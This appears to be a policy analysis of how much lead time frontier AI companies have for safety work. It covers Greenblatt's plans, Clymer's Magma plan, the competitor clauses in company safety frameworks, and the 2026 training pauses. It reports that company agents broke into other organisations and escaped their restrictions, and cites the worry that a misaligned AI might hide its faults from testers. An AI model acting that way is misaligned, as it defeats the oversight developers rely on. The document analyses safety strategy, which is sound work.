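| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Position of the followers |
|---|---|---|---|
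| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Perhaps ten years | The agreement binds them |
| B | The US government, which treats lead time as a top security priority | One to three years | The government tries to keep them behind |
| C | The leading company | Much of a lead of two to nine months | They race on, and their lag limits the delay |
| D | A group of 10 to 30 people inside a leading company | Almost none, but about 5% of the company's computing power | The leader races them at full speed |

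Plan C describes a follower's influence most directly. A leader that is six months ahead can delay for about six months in total before losing its lead, whether takeoff is fast or slow. Takeoff speed affects how much safety work fits into those months, since capable AI might do years of research in that time. Kokotajlo doubts this would be enough, because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers wouldn't find them by testing and repairing one model after another. He expects the work to take more than a year.

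Greenblatt counts the lead only against companies that are less willing to spend time on safety. A second-placed company that would slow down too doesn't reduce the time the leader can spend on safety. On Epoch AI's index, Google's best model was 2.8 points behind OpenAI's in May 2026, or roughly two to three months at 14 points a year. OpenAI would have had about that long if it had slowed down alone. If the leading American companies had all slowed down together, the limit would have been their lead over open-weight developers, about seven months by the same conversion. Coordination between these companies could therefore have more than doubled the time without any agreement with China.

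Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) advises an imaginary company, Magma, that takes these risks seriously. Clymer recommends that Magma scale up quickly until its AI noticeably speeds up research, and spend most of its safety effort before then on preparation. The plan can succeed by producing AI that people can trust to take over safety research, or by helping to bring about a long coordinated pause. In a third outcome, Magma lets competitors overtake it or even shuts itself down. It might do this if it were far behind and could use its resources better elsewhere, or if a public exit would persuade others to stop.

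Being overtaken is safe only if the company that overtakes is careful. Clymer therefore makes reducing the risks from other developers' AI a goal alongside making Magma's AI safe. Even if Magma had fallen behind, it could still help by sharing safety methods. OpenAI followed the same reasoning in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival qualified, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise.

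### What companies have written about their followers

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

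A competitor can therefore remove Anthropic's reason to stop just by staying a month or two behind. If several closely matched companies adopted the same rule, none would pause, although each might be willing to with a longer lead. How a company measures its lead also matters. In a fast takeoff, a rival three months behind might trail by several years of progress, but the leader could pause for only three months before the rival caught up.

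OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's rule depends on how close competitors are, while OpenAI's depends on what they release, so a reckless developer far behind OpenAI might trigger OpenAI's clause, but a careful one right behind it would not. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

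A reasonable argument for both clauses is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But the argument assumes that the company can judge its own carefulness, and every company near the frontier has a commercial reason to think its rivals are worse.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading companies stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's decisions in September.

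| Company | Date in 2026 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Training by trial and error of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
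| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | No end reported |

Two weeks would use between a twentieth and a quarter of the lead that Greenblatt allows for in Plan C. That is a real loss, and the August pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work while its rivals continue. But the pause is a weak test of whether OpenAI would accept being overtaken, because OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic was also holding back some of its work at the same time, so each company had less to lose to the other.

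The September pause is stronger evidence because it had no fixed end and covered OpenAI's own use of its best models. Withholding a model from the public doesn't alone use up a lead, since the developer can still use it for research, but a ban on using the model with tools slows that research. But OpenAI acted after its agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions, when it already faced a Senate investigation. Plan C requires a leader to stop for months because of a danger that hasn't yet caused visible harm, and none of these cases tested that.

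In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

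A company gives up little of its lead by admitting evaluators. It would give up more with the other two steps, which no company can take alone. Within days Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Meta was one of the companies closest behind the leaders on Epoch's index in May, so if it kept its pace, the others could slow down for only a few months before it caught up.
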